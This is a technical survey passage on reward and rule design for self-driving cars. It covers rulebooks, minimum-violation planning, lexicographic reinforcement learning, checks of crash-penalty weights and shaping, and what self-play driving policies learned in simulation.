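Thresholds matter even more under uncertainty. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) considers a car approaching pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead, any of whom might trip or step into the road. It measures a collision by the square of the impact speed, leaving the lane by the distance, obstruction of traffic by how far the car's speed drops below the limit, and discomfort by the square of the excess braking. If a program compared expected violations in strict order of rule priority, driving slightly slower would always score better, and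 the car would crawl past every occupied pavement. To avoid this, designers must decide how small a risk counts as zero, which trades safety against traffic flow just as choosing weights does.

### Rulebooks

In 2019, Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks, which pair each rule with a measure of violation and rank the rules. Two rules may rank equally or have no ranking relative to each other. According to Manas and colleagues, traffic laws rank high in the original proposal because breaking them has legal consequences.

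Suppose the designers rank collisions above everything else but leave progress and lane-keeping unranked. The rulebook then eliminates the two manoeuvres that touch the lorry. It also eliminates the two that stay over the line, because passing and returning is better on lane-keeping and no worse on progress. Two options remain: passing and returning, which is better on progress, and waiting, which is better on lane-keeping. The designers must add some way of choosing between them. Choosing at random at every time step would work poorly, since the car might pull out and then stop halfway.

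Leaving two rules unranked makes sense when nobody has settled which matters more, but the car must still choose an action when they conflict. Ranking every pair is a lot of work, because 12 rules form 66 pairs. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, reduces the work by sorting rules into groups for critical safety, road compliance, further safety measures and passenger comfort. Designers rank the groups and use simple defaults within each, such as giving priority to rules that protect pedestrians and cyclists. They can then reorder the groups for situations such as an approaching emergency vehicle.

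### Removing forbidden actions

Hard constraints rule out forbidden actions before the program compares the rest, so no gain in progress or comfort can outweigh a violation. Designers supply a test that each action must pass. If they forbid crossing solid lines, the car waits behind a lorry blocking its lane, but if they forbid only collisions, it can pass when it is safe to do so.

A program that rejects every rule violation fails when every available action breaks a rule. If an oncoming car appears while the program's car is beside a lorry it is overtaking, the car can't stay in the wrong lane and can't yet return to its own. If another driver pulls in close ahead, the car has lost its required gap whatever it does next. In both cases the program has no action left to choose, even though some options are much worse than others.

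*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) addresses this problem with a logic-based planner. An earlier version by Harders and Inclezan had two modes that rejected all forbidden actions, and a "Risky" mode that ignored the rules and took the shortest plan, even if pedestrians were crossing. Tummala and Inclezan instead choose among unlawful plans by adding up penalty points. On their initial scale, rolling through a stop sign adds 2 points and failing to stop for pedestrians adds 3, so a plan with two rolling stops ranks as worse than one that endangers people. The paper later refines the pedestrian penalty, but any sum of points can rank several minor violations as worse than a serious one unless the penalties are far enough apart.

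Engineers can also restrict hard constraints to the vehicle's physical limits. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with fixed limits on acceleration, steering and speed. Even collision avoidance is a penalty in this planner, though it carries the largest weight, so the planner can still look for the least harmful plan when none satisfies every rule.

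### A learned exception for the blocked lane

In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained policies to handle a blocked lane. They built 1,000 scenarios in CARLA, each with an 80-metre route and an object somewhere in the car's lane. German law normally forbids crossing a solid line but allows an exception when something blocks the lane.

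One solution is a weighted sum whose weights change with the situation. On an open road, the penalties for leaving the lane and leaving the road apply in full. Near an obstacle, the program multiplies both by 0.1 and leaves the collision penalty unchanged. A car that reaches the end of the route earns 60 points if it is in the correct lane, or 10 if it is in the wrong lateral position.

The lane penalty grows with distance. If its additional scaling factor is 1, driving 20 metres in the oncoming lane subtracts 20 points at the normal rate and 2 under the exception. Passing would be worthwhile in both cases because the 60 points for reaching the end outweigh the penalty. The exception may therefore help mainly during training, by reducing a penalty that the policy incurs long before it first completes the route.

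The researchers varied both the reward and the kind of action that the policy chose. Some policies controlled acceleration and steering directly, while others chose a sideways position and left a conventional program to generate and follow the path. The researchers tested direct control with two learning algorithms, Rainbow and DreamerV3. The scenarios were too difficult for both, and adding the rulebook had no clear effect. DreamerV3 did consistently better when it chose whole paths, and better still with the rulebook added. One plausible reason is that choosing a path around the obstacle takes a single decision, whereas a policy with direct control has to discover a long sequence of steering movements before the smaller penalty helps.

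Even the best version did not complete every scenario. In most of its failures, the car returned to its own lane too early. The reward may have contributed, because the penalty for each metre in the oncoming lane rises tenfold where the exception ends, so the policy gains by returning before that point. Bogdoll and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a designer could do so by extending the exception until the whole car has cleared the obstacle.

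The program also relied on the simulator to identify when the exception applied. A real car would have to distinguish a broken-down lorry from one waiting at a red light, and a mistake could send it into the oncoming lane past a queue of stationary traffic. The scenarios contain only a route and one obstacle, so they do not show whether the policy would wait for oncoming vehicles before pulling out.

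Constant and colleagues reach a similar design using the economic analysis of law. They argue that a legal rule changes the context in which a driver acts, and that each context can have its own ranking of outcomes. In their simulation, staying in the lane ranks above crossing a solid line, but crossing ranks higher when the context calls for yielding to an emergency vehicle. The designer again has to list the contexts and the car has to recognise them, although the mechanism differs from a reward weight.

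Designers can also write the exception into the rule itself. Manas and colleagues describe a framework that adds layers of exceptions to base rules, so it can record that an illegal-looking manoeuvre was permissible in an emergency. Under such a rule, a car that passes the lorry correctly commits no violation, so no trade-off is needed. This is the clearest solution for conflicts that the law has already settled. It can't cover every conflict because, as Halder and colleagues point out, the number of possible combinations of conflicting rules quickly becomes unmanageable.

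### Planning for the smallest violation

Minimum-violation planning handles combinations of conflicting rules that nobody listed in advance. The planner searches for the path that breaks the least important rules by the smallest amount. Halder and colleagues would use it only after an ordinary planner has failed to find a lawful path and a second program has failed to repair one. Because the path would break rules by design, they recommend that a remote operator or an automatic check approve it. Without approval, they recommend that the car perform a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

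Planners usually enforce a strict order of rules by solving one optimisation problem per rule. The planner first minimises violation of the most important rule, then minimises violation of the next without making the first any worse, and so on. This is slow, and each step restricts the ones that follow.

Halder and colleagues instead extend the calculation behind the weights of 32, 4 and 1. Each rule gets its own group of binary digits in a single number, with the most important rule on the left. Three digits cover the six progress grades and two cover the three lane grades, so hitting the lorry becomes 1 100 00, or 48. Because every violation has a highest grade, no rule's value can overflow its group of digits, so comparing two such numbers always gives the same result as comparing the rules one by one.

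In a test with 12 rules and 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, solving rule by rule took 4.9 seconds on average and found no feasible plan in 51.3% of scenarios. The single-number method took 0.38 seconds, and where both methods found a plan, the plans were nearly identical in quality. In one demonstration, the car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane, started to cross a busy junction and then braked hard when an impatient driver cut in.

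The weights represent the order exactly, but the search for a plan is approximate. The planner tries random variations of a path and keeps the best, so it can miss a better one. Other search methods found a better plan in 7% to 26% of scenarios. The planner also assumes that other road users keep their present velocity. It takes 0.38 seconds on average, which is still too slow to update its path every 0.2 seconds as intended.

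Hajieghrary and colleagues accept a looser order of priority in exchange for speed. Their planner sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency), with weights from 100 million down to 1. They state that these weights favour the higher tiers but don't guarantee their priority. Because the planner squares each violation, going one millimetre beyond the permitted distance from the road edge adds a penalty of only 100, the same as leaving a following gap ten metres too short. Trading one of these violations for the other is harmless, but it shows that the order is not strict.

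The planner's median solving time was 28 milliseconds. Its longest solution took 5.74 seconds without a limit on processor time, and 104 milliseconds with a limit of 90 milliseconds. In 150 scenarios based on recordings from Waymo, a robotaxi company, its average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. Some individual results were worse, mostly in the hardest scenarios. Compliance fell by 2.9 points for avoiding surfaces that cars should not drive on, 2.3 for speed limits and 2.1 for staying on the drivable part of the road.

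Twelve of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crossings, have no term in the planner. Good scores on those rules reflect either scenarios where the rules rarely applied or side effects of other terms. The planner does record how far it relaxed each of its own rules at every step, so an engineer can check this afterwards.

### Priority orders in learning

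Exact weights are much harder to use in reinforcement learning. Halder and colleagues have ten rules with 31 grades each and two yes-or-no rules, so their largest weight is 2⁵¹, a 16-digit number. Neural networks usually calculate with about seven significant digits, so rounding would erase the less important rules. The policy also has to compare estimated averages rather than known outcomes. If the estimated collision risk is 1.000% for one action and 1.001% for another, strict priority chooses the first however much progress it loses, even though the estimates are not nearly accurate enough to tell the two apart.

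Researchers have built priority orders into the learning algorithm itself. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) trains separate estimates of rule violations and ordinary reward. In its basic version, the agent first minimises expected violations and uses reward last, to choose among actions that are still tied. *LexiSafe* (2026) puts safety before reward when learning from recorded data, and *LPPG-RL* (2025) develops a more general training method for ordered objectives.

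The most direct test in driving comes from Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. They rank safety first, followed by risk, lane-keeping, progress and comfort. They expected strict priority to make the car give up significant progress for a negligible gain in clearance, and perhaps never move, so they added a tolerance. Their method chooses an action as follows:

1. For each objective, a neural network estimates the range of returns that each action might produce, not only the average.
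2. The program scores each action by how close its range comes to the best value that any action offers at each point of the range.
3. Starting with safety, it compares the actions in pairs. If two scores differ by more than the tolerance, the better action wins and no lower objective can reverse the result.
4. Pairs that tie move on to the next objective, and the policy chooses at random from the actions that remain at the end.

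The algorithm applies the same filter during training, so the estimate for progress excludes later actions ruled out for safety.

They compared the method with weighted sums that used the weighting scheme from their 2025 reward, on the same kind of simulated junctions. The table gives results for the densest traffic, averaged over three training runs. In the "partial order" policies, risk and lane-keeping were not ranked against each other.

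| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 43.4% | 53.8% | 2.6% |
| Weighted sum, ensemble of networks | 49.8% | 48.5% | 1.5% |
| Full order, tolerance 0.4 | 45.5% | 51.2% | 3.2% |
| Full order, tolerance 0.2 | 63.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% |
| Partial order, tolerance 0.2 | 64.2% | 34.3% | 1.4% |

With the smaller tolerance, the priority order cut collisions by about a third compared with the plain weighted sum. A policy that estimated each objective separately but averaged the estimates reached the goal in only 39.1% of drives, so separate estimates do not explain the gain. The outcomes in the fourth row add up to 99.7%, so the car hardly ever got stuck.

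However, most of the benefit disappears at a tolerance of 0.4, and Abouelazm and colleagues tested no value below 0.2, so their results don't show how close to strict priority a policy can come before it freezes. The tolerance applies to rescaled scores, not to metres or collision probabilities, so a designer has to find a suitable value by experiment. The weighted-sum success rate also had a standard deviation of almost 18 percentage points between runs, and three training runs are few for such a noisy comparison.

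Planners can thus follow a strict order over graded violations, but the best learned driver follows one only approximately and still crashes in about a third of drives through dense traffic. Its five objectives include no conflicting traffic laws. Because lane-keeping ranks above progress, a policy that followed this order strictly would wait behind the broken-down lorry.

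## Checking the reward by calculation before training

Before training a policy, designers can find many of the reward's faults on paper, such as a priority order that would leave a car waiting behind a broken-down lorry. They describe two or three short drives, add up the rewards for each, and check whether the totals rank the drives as people would. Training can hide such faults, because a poor result may also come from the learning algorithm.

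Knox and colleagues developed eight checks of this kind. A designer could work through them in the following order:

1. Write out the whole problem, including the discount factor, the length of a time step and the events that end a drive. Gaps suggest that the designers have not thought it through.
2. Look for missing outcomes. If no term covers the passengers' experience, the reward is indifferent to it.
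3. Look for double counting, as when a collision penalty and a repair bill both charge for the same dent.
4. Separate the terms that measure outcomes from reward shaping, and find out whether the shaping could change which policy is best.
5. Choose two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way, and check that the better one has the higher return.
6. Calculate the indifference point, the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Compare it with a risk that people accept.
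7. After training, look for loopholes. If the policy keeps doing something undesirable, compare the return of that drive with the return of the same drive without the bad behaviour.
8. Be wary of adjusting the reward by trial and error until a policy looks right. The result may suit only one algorithm and one set of roads.

In the journal version of their paper, Knox and colleagues treat missing outcomes, unsafe shaping, wrong rankings, excessive risk and loopholes as flaws. They treat double counting, an incomplete description, and trial and error only as warnings.

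### What the checks found

Knox and colleagues reviewed the rewards in 19 publications, 13 of which included shaping. They examined ten of the 19 closely, mostly with help from their authors. For nine of the ten, they could compare the scores of a parked car and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible. The car that crashed scored higher than the parked car in seven of the nine.

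The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 is one of the seven. It gives 1 point per metre of progress, while total collision damage subtracts only 0.00002 points. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway earns about 501 points and a parked car earns none. (Another of the seven was for a racing video game, where this ranking matters less.)

The other two rewards ranked the drives correctly but allowed very frequent crashes. The stricter one subtracts 0.1 points for each step and each acceleration, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. Over a 40-metre route, a successful drive scores about −31, a parked car −120 and a crash about −2,342. Driving and parking therefore score equally at about 25 successful drives per crash, or one crash every 1.02 km. (The preprint gives −515.71 for the crash, which leaves out the car's speed, but its final result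 matches the correct figure.) Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that. None of the nine rewards required even that level of safety.

A car trained with a reward that fails these checks may still drive safely, because a safe arrival usually scores higher than a crash. The failure matters when safe driving isn't possible, for example in a snowstorm, or when the policy isn't yet good enough to drive safely.

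All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. Knox reports in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that 92% of 24 experts surveyed later had designed their most recent reward this way. In an exercise based on a simple game about finding food and water, which has far fewer outcomes to weigh than driving, 53% of experts wrote a reward that failed in a harder version of the game.

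### Newer rewards

In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues still listed a framework for validating rewards as future work. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey on newer rewards, although hand-written terms for collisions, TTC and progress remain in use. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes these terms as one way to refine driving models after their initial training. Several recent papers include enough numbers for a partial check.

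*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) awards 1 point for arriving and subtracts 0.75 for each collision. A collision doesn't end the drive, so a car that crashes once and then arrives scores 0.25, more than the 0 for a car that never moves.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) awards 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those figures alone, driving earns a higher expected reward than staying parked unless more than 71% of trips end in a collision with a vehicle. For pedestrians and cyclists, the threshold is 62.5%. The method also controls risk separately from the reward.

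A margin term can upset the ranking too. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System* (2024) subtracts 200 points for a collision and another 200 at every step where the TTC is below its threshold. Two steps with a short TTC therefore carry twice the penalty of a crash. If a crash ends the drive, a car with a short TTC may lose fewer points by crashing immediately than by taking several steps to get clear.

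Some designers deliberately vary the crash penalty between simulated drivers. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give each driver a random crash weight between 0 and 1 to create varied traffic. At a weight of 0.1, a crash at 10 m/s subtracts 0.2 points, less than the 0.25 points earned for reaching one waypoint. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) draws its weight from 0 to 3 and awards 1 point for arriving. Even at a weight of 3, a crash at 10 m/s subtracts only 4 points, so if a crash prevents arrival, driving scores the same on average as staying parked when one trip in five ends in a crash. Reckless drivers may be useful as training traffic, but designers should repeat the calculation with the weights they intend to use on the road.

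### The crash risk that a reward accepts

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use an example in which arriving is worth 10 points, crashing −50 and staying parked 0. If q is the probability of a crash, driving and parking score equally when

10(1 − q) − 50q = 0, which gives q = 1/6

Five arrivals earn 50 points, and one crash loses 50. If trips are 10 km long and the crash happens halfway through the sixth, the car breaks even at one crash per 55 km. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 points per trip, so under this reward it scores higher than a car that stays parked.

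The same calculation can start from a target crash rate and give the penalty needed to match it. Knox and colleagues' estimates imply that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds drive about 2,000 km per crash. The estimates assume that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so sober drivers of that age would drive about 75,000 km per crash. The table shows the penalty for each rate, with 10 km trips and 10 points for arriving.

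| Target | Distance per crash | Crash penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 55 km | 50 |
| Drunk drivers aged 16–17 | about 2,000 km | about 2,000 |
| Sober drivers aged 16–17 | about 75,000 km | about 75,000 |

Arriving earns one point per kilometre here, so the crash penalty in points roughly equals the distance per crash in kilometres. The human rates come from police-reported American crashes in 2014 and 2015, so they are dated and omit many minor collisions. Drivers aged 16 and 17 crash more often per kilometre than any other age group in the comparison, so matching a typical adult's crash rate would require an even larger penalty.

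Trip length matters just as much. If the training drives are only 100 metres long and arriving still earns 10 points, the penalty corresponding to one crash per 75,000 km rises to 7.5 million points. A designer who copies a crash penalty from another project without checking its route lengths may therefore set a very different tolerance for crashes.

A common objection to large crash penalties is that the policy will learn not to drive. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that policies trained with purely negative rewards settled near zero speed, and that another reward, dominated by large safety penalties, often made the car too cautious. The first result is better explained by the lack of a reward for progress than by the size of the crash penalty, but the second supports the objection. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small crash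 penalty that is raised during training. Both approaches still allow a final reward that penalizes crashes enough to require an acceptable level of safety.

The training algorithm can also invalidate the designers' calculations. Knox warns about clipping, which replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. If a collision is scored −1,000,000 and an arrival +1, clipping to the range from −1 to 1 changes the collision penalty to −1. Driving then scores higher on average than staying parked as long as fewer than half of all trips end in a crash.

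Discounting has a similar effect. Knox and colleagues calculate returns without it, but most of the algorithms in their survey use it. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, the reward for arriving adds almost nothing to the discounted return at the start of a 10 km trip. Designers should calculate both the undiscounted return, which describes what they want, and the discounted return, which describes what training will favour.

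### Scoring a reward against human rankings

Muslimani and colleagues turn the comparison of drives into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of drives, or pairs of policies with known odds of each outcome, and a program ranks the same pairs by expected return. If there are no ties, the score is

(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. In the example above, most people would probably rank arriving first, staying parked second, a 10% risk of crashing third and a certain crash last. The reward reverses the middle two. Five of the six pairs agree and one does not, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

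The score counts every pair equally, so designers also need to look at which pairs disagree. Here the score looks respectable because only one pair is wrong, but that pair determines whether a car that crashes on every tenth trip should be on the road.

In a study with 11 practitioners, participants picked rewards that produced good policies 41% more often when they had access to the score. The task was again the food-and-water game, so the benefit for driving is unknown. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the work from tuning rewards to learning them.

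### Waiting at a red light

Designers can check the reward term for a traffic rule by comparing the total reward for obeying the rule with the total reward for breaking it. Abouelazm and colleagues published the weights of their 2025 reward, so readers can make this comparison for a red light. The researchers did not make the comparison themselves, and they tested only junctions without traffic signals.

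Under those weights, the car loses 0.125 points for each step it stands still and 1 point for breaking a traffic rule. The paper doesn't give the length of a step, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.1 seconds, which is usual in CARLA. The other assumptions are that the car is penalized once for the violation and that there is no discounting.

| Wait | Cost of waiting | Cost of running the light |
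|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 1 | 1 |
| 10 s | 12.5 | 1 |
| 30 s | 37.5 | 1 |
| 60 s | 75 | 1 |

If the junction is clear, running the red light scores higher than waiting whenever the wait is longer than 0.8 seconds. With half-second steps, this threshold would be 4 seconds, still far shorter than most red lights.

The published formula also allows a penalty for every step the car spends in the junction, which changes the result. Crossing 20 metres at the desired speed of 4 m/s takes 50 steps and loses the car 50 points, so it scores better by waiting for up to 40 seconds. Whether a penalty applies once or at every step can matter more than its size.

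The one-off penalty would have to exceed 75 points to make a 60-second wait worthwhile, while a crash at top speed loses the car only 50. With a penalty just above 75, a car that could no longer stop for the light would still do better to cross safely, because it could then earn up to 50 points for arriving. If the penalty were large enough, though, the car would lose fewer points by crashing before the line.

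It is better not to penalize lawful waiting. Toromanoff and colleagues' reward, included in Knox and colleagues' survey, sets the desired speed according to traffic lights and obstacles. If the desired speed at a red light is zero, a stationary car loses no reward, and even a small penalty for crossing is enough to make waiting the better option.

Time limits can also change the result. Another reward in the survey, by Wang and colleagues, gives 100 points for arriving, −10 for running a red light and −50 for running out of time, and each of these ends the drive. A car with plenty of time scores 110 points less by running the light than by waiting and then arriving. But if its time is about to expire while it waits, it loses 50 points by staying and only 10 by running the light.

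### Fines and money as a common unit

These comparisons depend on weights that somebody chose, often by trial and error. Legal penalties would be hard to use as a less arbitrary scale. Knox and colleagues point out that they come in several units, including fines, time spent with police and courts, and sometimes prison. Penalties also leave out costs to other people and differ between regions.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms need no separate weights. Some prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $11.60.

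If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour (an invented figure), thirty seconds at a red light costs about 17 cents, the same as a one-in-70-million risk of death. Leaving aside injuries and damage, running the light would save more than it costs if it added less risk than that, which might be true at an empty junction at night.

Running a red light is illegal whatever the outcome, so the reward needs a separate penalty for the violation. The expected fine may be too small to serve as that penalty. If the fine is $100 and the police catch one offence in a thousand, the expected fine is 10 cents, and the reward still favors running the light. A simulator detects every violation, so designers can charge the full fine each time. Expressing the reward in money makes the trade-offs explicit, but someone still has to decide how much obeying the law is worth when a violation would go undetected.

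### Is a safety margin an outcome?

Knox and colleagues class distance rewards as shaping because they think rewards should measure outcomes, and keeping a distance is only a way to avoid a crash. Distance rewards can also encourage unwanted behaviour. Wang and colleagues' reward, for example, adds 0.02 points per metre of longitudinal distance to the nearest vehicle, up to 20 metres, and 0.1 points per metre of lateral distance, up to 3.5 metres. On an empty road this comes to 0.75 points at every time step of the planned path, so the term by itself rewards the car for taking longer.

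A near miss is itself a bad outcome because it frightens people. Abouelazm and colleagues note that riskier driving increases passengers' discomfort and agitation. Knox and colleagues describe passengers' fear when a driver brakes late, even if the situation turns out to have been safe, and they count passengers' experience among the outcomes a reward should cover. The same reasoning applies to a cyclist when a car passes thirty centimetres away.

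A safety margin can also count as an outcome if the law requires it. Knox and colleagues are unsure whether a reward for keeping to the right-hand lane is shaping, because some American states require it and others don't. The term measures compliance only in the states that do. By the same logic, a penalty for passing a cyclist closer than 1.5 metres measures compliance in German towns, where the law requires that distance.

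Both sides are partly right about margin terms. A penalty for gaps that frighten people or break the law belongs in the true reward, and it should end once the gap is neither frightening nor illegal. Extra reward for a gap of 80 metres instead of 60 is shaping, because the larger gap doesn't make anyone less afraid. The size of the penalty should also reflect the fear or the offence. If designers raise it to account for crashes too, they count that harm twice, since the collision penalty already covers it.

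### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers who still want extra guidance can use potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that says how promising it is. When the car moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

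F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 0 when the gap to the car ahead is 30 metres or more and −1 when it is 10 metres. Without discounting, the ego vehicle loses 1 point when it closes from 30 metres to 10 and regains it when it drops back to 30. These extra rewards cancel, so the ego vehicle cannot collect points by repeatedly closing and reopening the gap. A bonus for opening the gap, with no matching penalty for closing it, would reward the ego vehicle each time it repeated this manoeuvre.

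Because of this cancelling, the shaping does not change which policy is best. Muslimani and colleagues prove that if drives have unlimited length and all begin from the same mix of starting situations, the shaping also does not change how any two policies rank against each other, even two bad ones.

Because real drives end, the final potential remains in the sum. If the potential measures progress, a car that crashes just short of its destination keeps most of the credit. Designers can prevent this by setting the potential to zero however the drive ends. Knox adds that people often overlook the method's assumptions, one of which is that the learner stores a separate value for each situation, which a neural network does not do.

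Wiewiora proves that potential-based shaping has the same effect on several learning algorithms as changing their initial estimates of future reward (*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*). The potential therefore acts as a first guess that experience can correct.

The guarantee also limits what potential-based shaping can do for safety margins. Without discounting, a car that closes to 10 metres and stays there loses 1 point once and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.99, it gains 0.01 points per step while it tailgates, which gradually offsets the initial loss. Shaping can help a policy discover sooner that short gaps lead to crashes, but it cannot make tailgating a worse choice than keeping a safe distance if the true reward doesn't. Designers who want the car to keep its distance for other people's sake have to put a penalty for short gaps in the true reward.

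## Testing what the trained driver has learned

Designers can calculate how a reward ranks the drives they thought of, but they also have to watch what the policy does, because training can produce drives that nobody anticipated.

Policies trained by self-play are the most revealing to test. In self-play, one policy controls many or all of the vehicles in a simulated scene and learns from interacting with copies of itself. These policies are usually trained without human driving data, though some newer methods use it. If a policy trained without that data stops at a stop sign, the cause must be the reward, the map or the simulated traffic, whereas a policy that imitates people might stop because people do.

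### Gigaflow and reward conditioning

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving policy through self-play using Gigaflow, a simulator and training method described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. In a long test among copies of itself, the policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road.

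Gigaflow's drivers do not all have the same reward. The method uses reward conditioning, which works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws random weights for every driver. One might lose 3 points for a crash and another 0.3.
2. Each driver observes its own weights.
3. Each driver earns reward according to those weights, so the policy learns which behaviour suits which weights.
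4. After training, the designers fix the weights and thereby choose a driving style.

Besides varying the training traffic, random weights let designers change one weight later without training again.

Three papers from 2026 use this method. In the table, C is a weight drawn at random from the range shown, and v is the speed in metres per second.

| Term | Sisask et al. | *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* | *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* |
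|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | −C(1 + 0.1v), C from 0 to 1 | −(C + 0.1v), C from 0 to 3 | −(C + 0.1v), C from 0 to 3 |
| Speeding | None | −0.1 per step above a limit of 5 to 50 m/s | −C per step, C from 0 to 1 |
| Short TTC | None | −0.1 per step below a threshold of 0 to 10 s | None |
| Red light | −C, C from 0 to 1 | None | −C, C from 0 to 1 |
| Stop sign | None | None | None |
| Progress | +0.25 per waypoint | +1 at the goal | +1 at the goal |

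Only one of the three rewards has a margin term, and none penalises a missed stop. The simulator used in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* has no traffic lights or stop signs.

That paper's speed and time-to-collision (TTC) terms are fixed penalties. At ten steps a second, a car loses 1 point for each second it spends below its TTC threshold, so four seconds below the threshold carry the same penalty as a crash at 10 m/s under the highest crash weight. A term based on TTC alone does not penalise tailgating at a steady speed. In one dense motorway scene, drivers with the "aggressive" weights (a 1-second threshold) tailgated each other, while those with the "cautious" weights (8 seconds) kept noticeably longer gaps.

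*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* sets its speed limit at the recorded human driver's top speed plus a tolerance of 1 to 5 m/s. After training, its designers select a "careful-driver" setting in which the speeding weight is zero. The penalty may have been unnecessary in the simulator, which also caps each car's speed, but a designer who reuses those weights elsewhere would have no reward term to discourage speeding. The red-light term has a stronger effect than its penalty alone, because a car that runs the light must then stand still and loses the chance of a point at its goal.

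### Changing one weight at a time

Designers can check whether a reward weight has the intended effect by changing only that weight. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports this test for a policy driving among simple rule-based cars in 1,000 scenes, starting from the "normal" weights.

| Change | At-fault collisions | Mean speed | Comfort violations per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 8.95 m/s | 0.62 |
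| Speed limit from 20 to 10 m/s | 3.6% | 6.72 m/s | 4.83 |
| Crash weight from 3 to 0.3 | 4.9% | 9.16 m/s | 0.47 |
| TTC threshold from 3 s to 0 | 4.8% | 9.69 m/s | 0.23 |
| Comfort weight to 0 | 3.9% | 9.79 m/s | 5.12 |

Switching off the time-to-collision (TTC) term raised collisions from 37 to 48 in 1,000 scenes, about as much as cutting the crash weight to a tenth, though chance may account for part of the difference. The lower speed limit had a much clearer side effect, raising comfort violations almost eightfold, presumably because the car kept braking to stay within the limit. Cutting the weight for lane alignment to about a fiftieth had no visible effect.

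Sisask et al. looked for the same link in their training records. Drivers with a crash weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although random pairing would put at least one of them in only 19% of pairs. The weight for leaving the road mattered only below 0.25. Above that, drivers left the road equally often, so raising the weight further would probably make no difference.

### Which rules emerged in Tartu

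Sisask and his colleagues at the University of Tartu want to use a driving policy trained by self-play on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. In August 2026 they reported what their policies had learned from a detailed map with 436 km of lanes. Each training scene covered a 200-metre square and held 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, along with stationary vehicles and pedestrians who followed fixed paths. The reward also had terms for lane position, direction and hard acceleration.

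The researchers then built scenes to test four kinds of behaviour that no penalty covered, and judged the results by hand. They tested a small transformer network with about 640,000 parameters, and set its reward weights to the strictest values used in training.

| Situation | Scenes | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| A turn that needs a lane change first | 128 | Turned from the wrong lane once |
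| A car on a side road with a stop line meets one on the main road | 63 | Side-road car gave way in 41%, main-road car in 59% |
| A pedestrian waits at a crossing | 64 | Stopped in 39% |
| A pedestrian walks over the crossing | 64 | Stopped in 14%, passed behind in 71%, passed in front in 15% |

The policy probably learned to turn from the correct lane partly because of the map. During training, the program placed waypoints along routes that cars may legally drive, and a car had to come within 1 to 3 metres of a waypoint to earn its reward. The reward therefore often depended on being in the correct lane. The timing of the lane changes was less like a human driver's. The policy usually changed lanes almost at once before right turns, but waited until 1 to 3 seconds before left turns. It controlled only steering and acceleration, so it could not signal these late lane changes.

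The policy learned to give way, but not according to priority. The two cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way more often than the car that should have. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one of the 63 scenes. The same policy controlled both cars, and the reward is the same whichever car goes first, as long as they don't touch. Copies of one policy can therefore use any shared habit to decide which goes first. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and might not brake in time if it pulled out.

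The yielding rate at crossings depends on what counts as yielding. Sisask et al. count passing behind a walking pedestrian as yielding, which gives a rate of 85%. If only stopping counts, the rate is 14%. The reward penalises hitting a pedestrian but not frightening one, so passing close behind scores as well as waiting. The simulated pedestrians also never hesitate or step back when a car approaches, as real people might.

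The effects of the missing margin term also appeared in recorded American scenes, where the researchers examined 56 failures. In 13% of them, the car left too little room beside a vehicle it was passing. In another 14%, it hit a vehicle that had braked in front of it, or hit one while coming from the side. The figures exclude passes that were too close but did not end in failure.

### How the driver got past red lights

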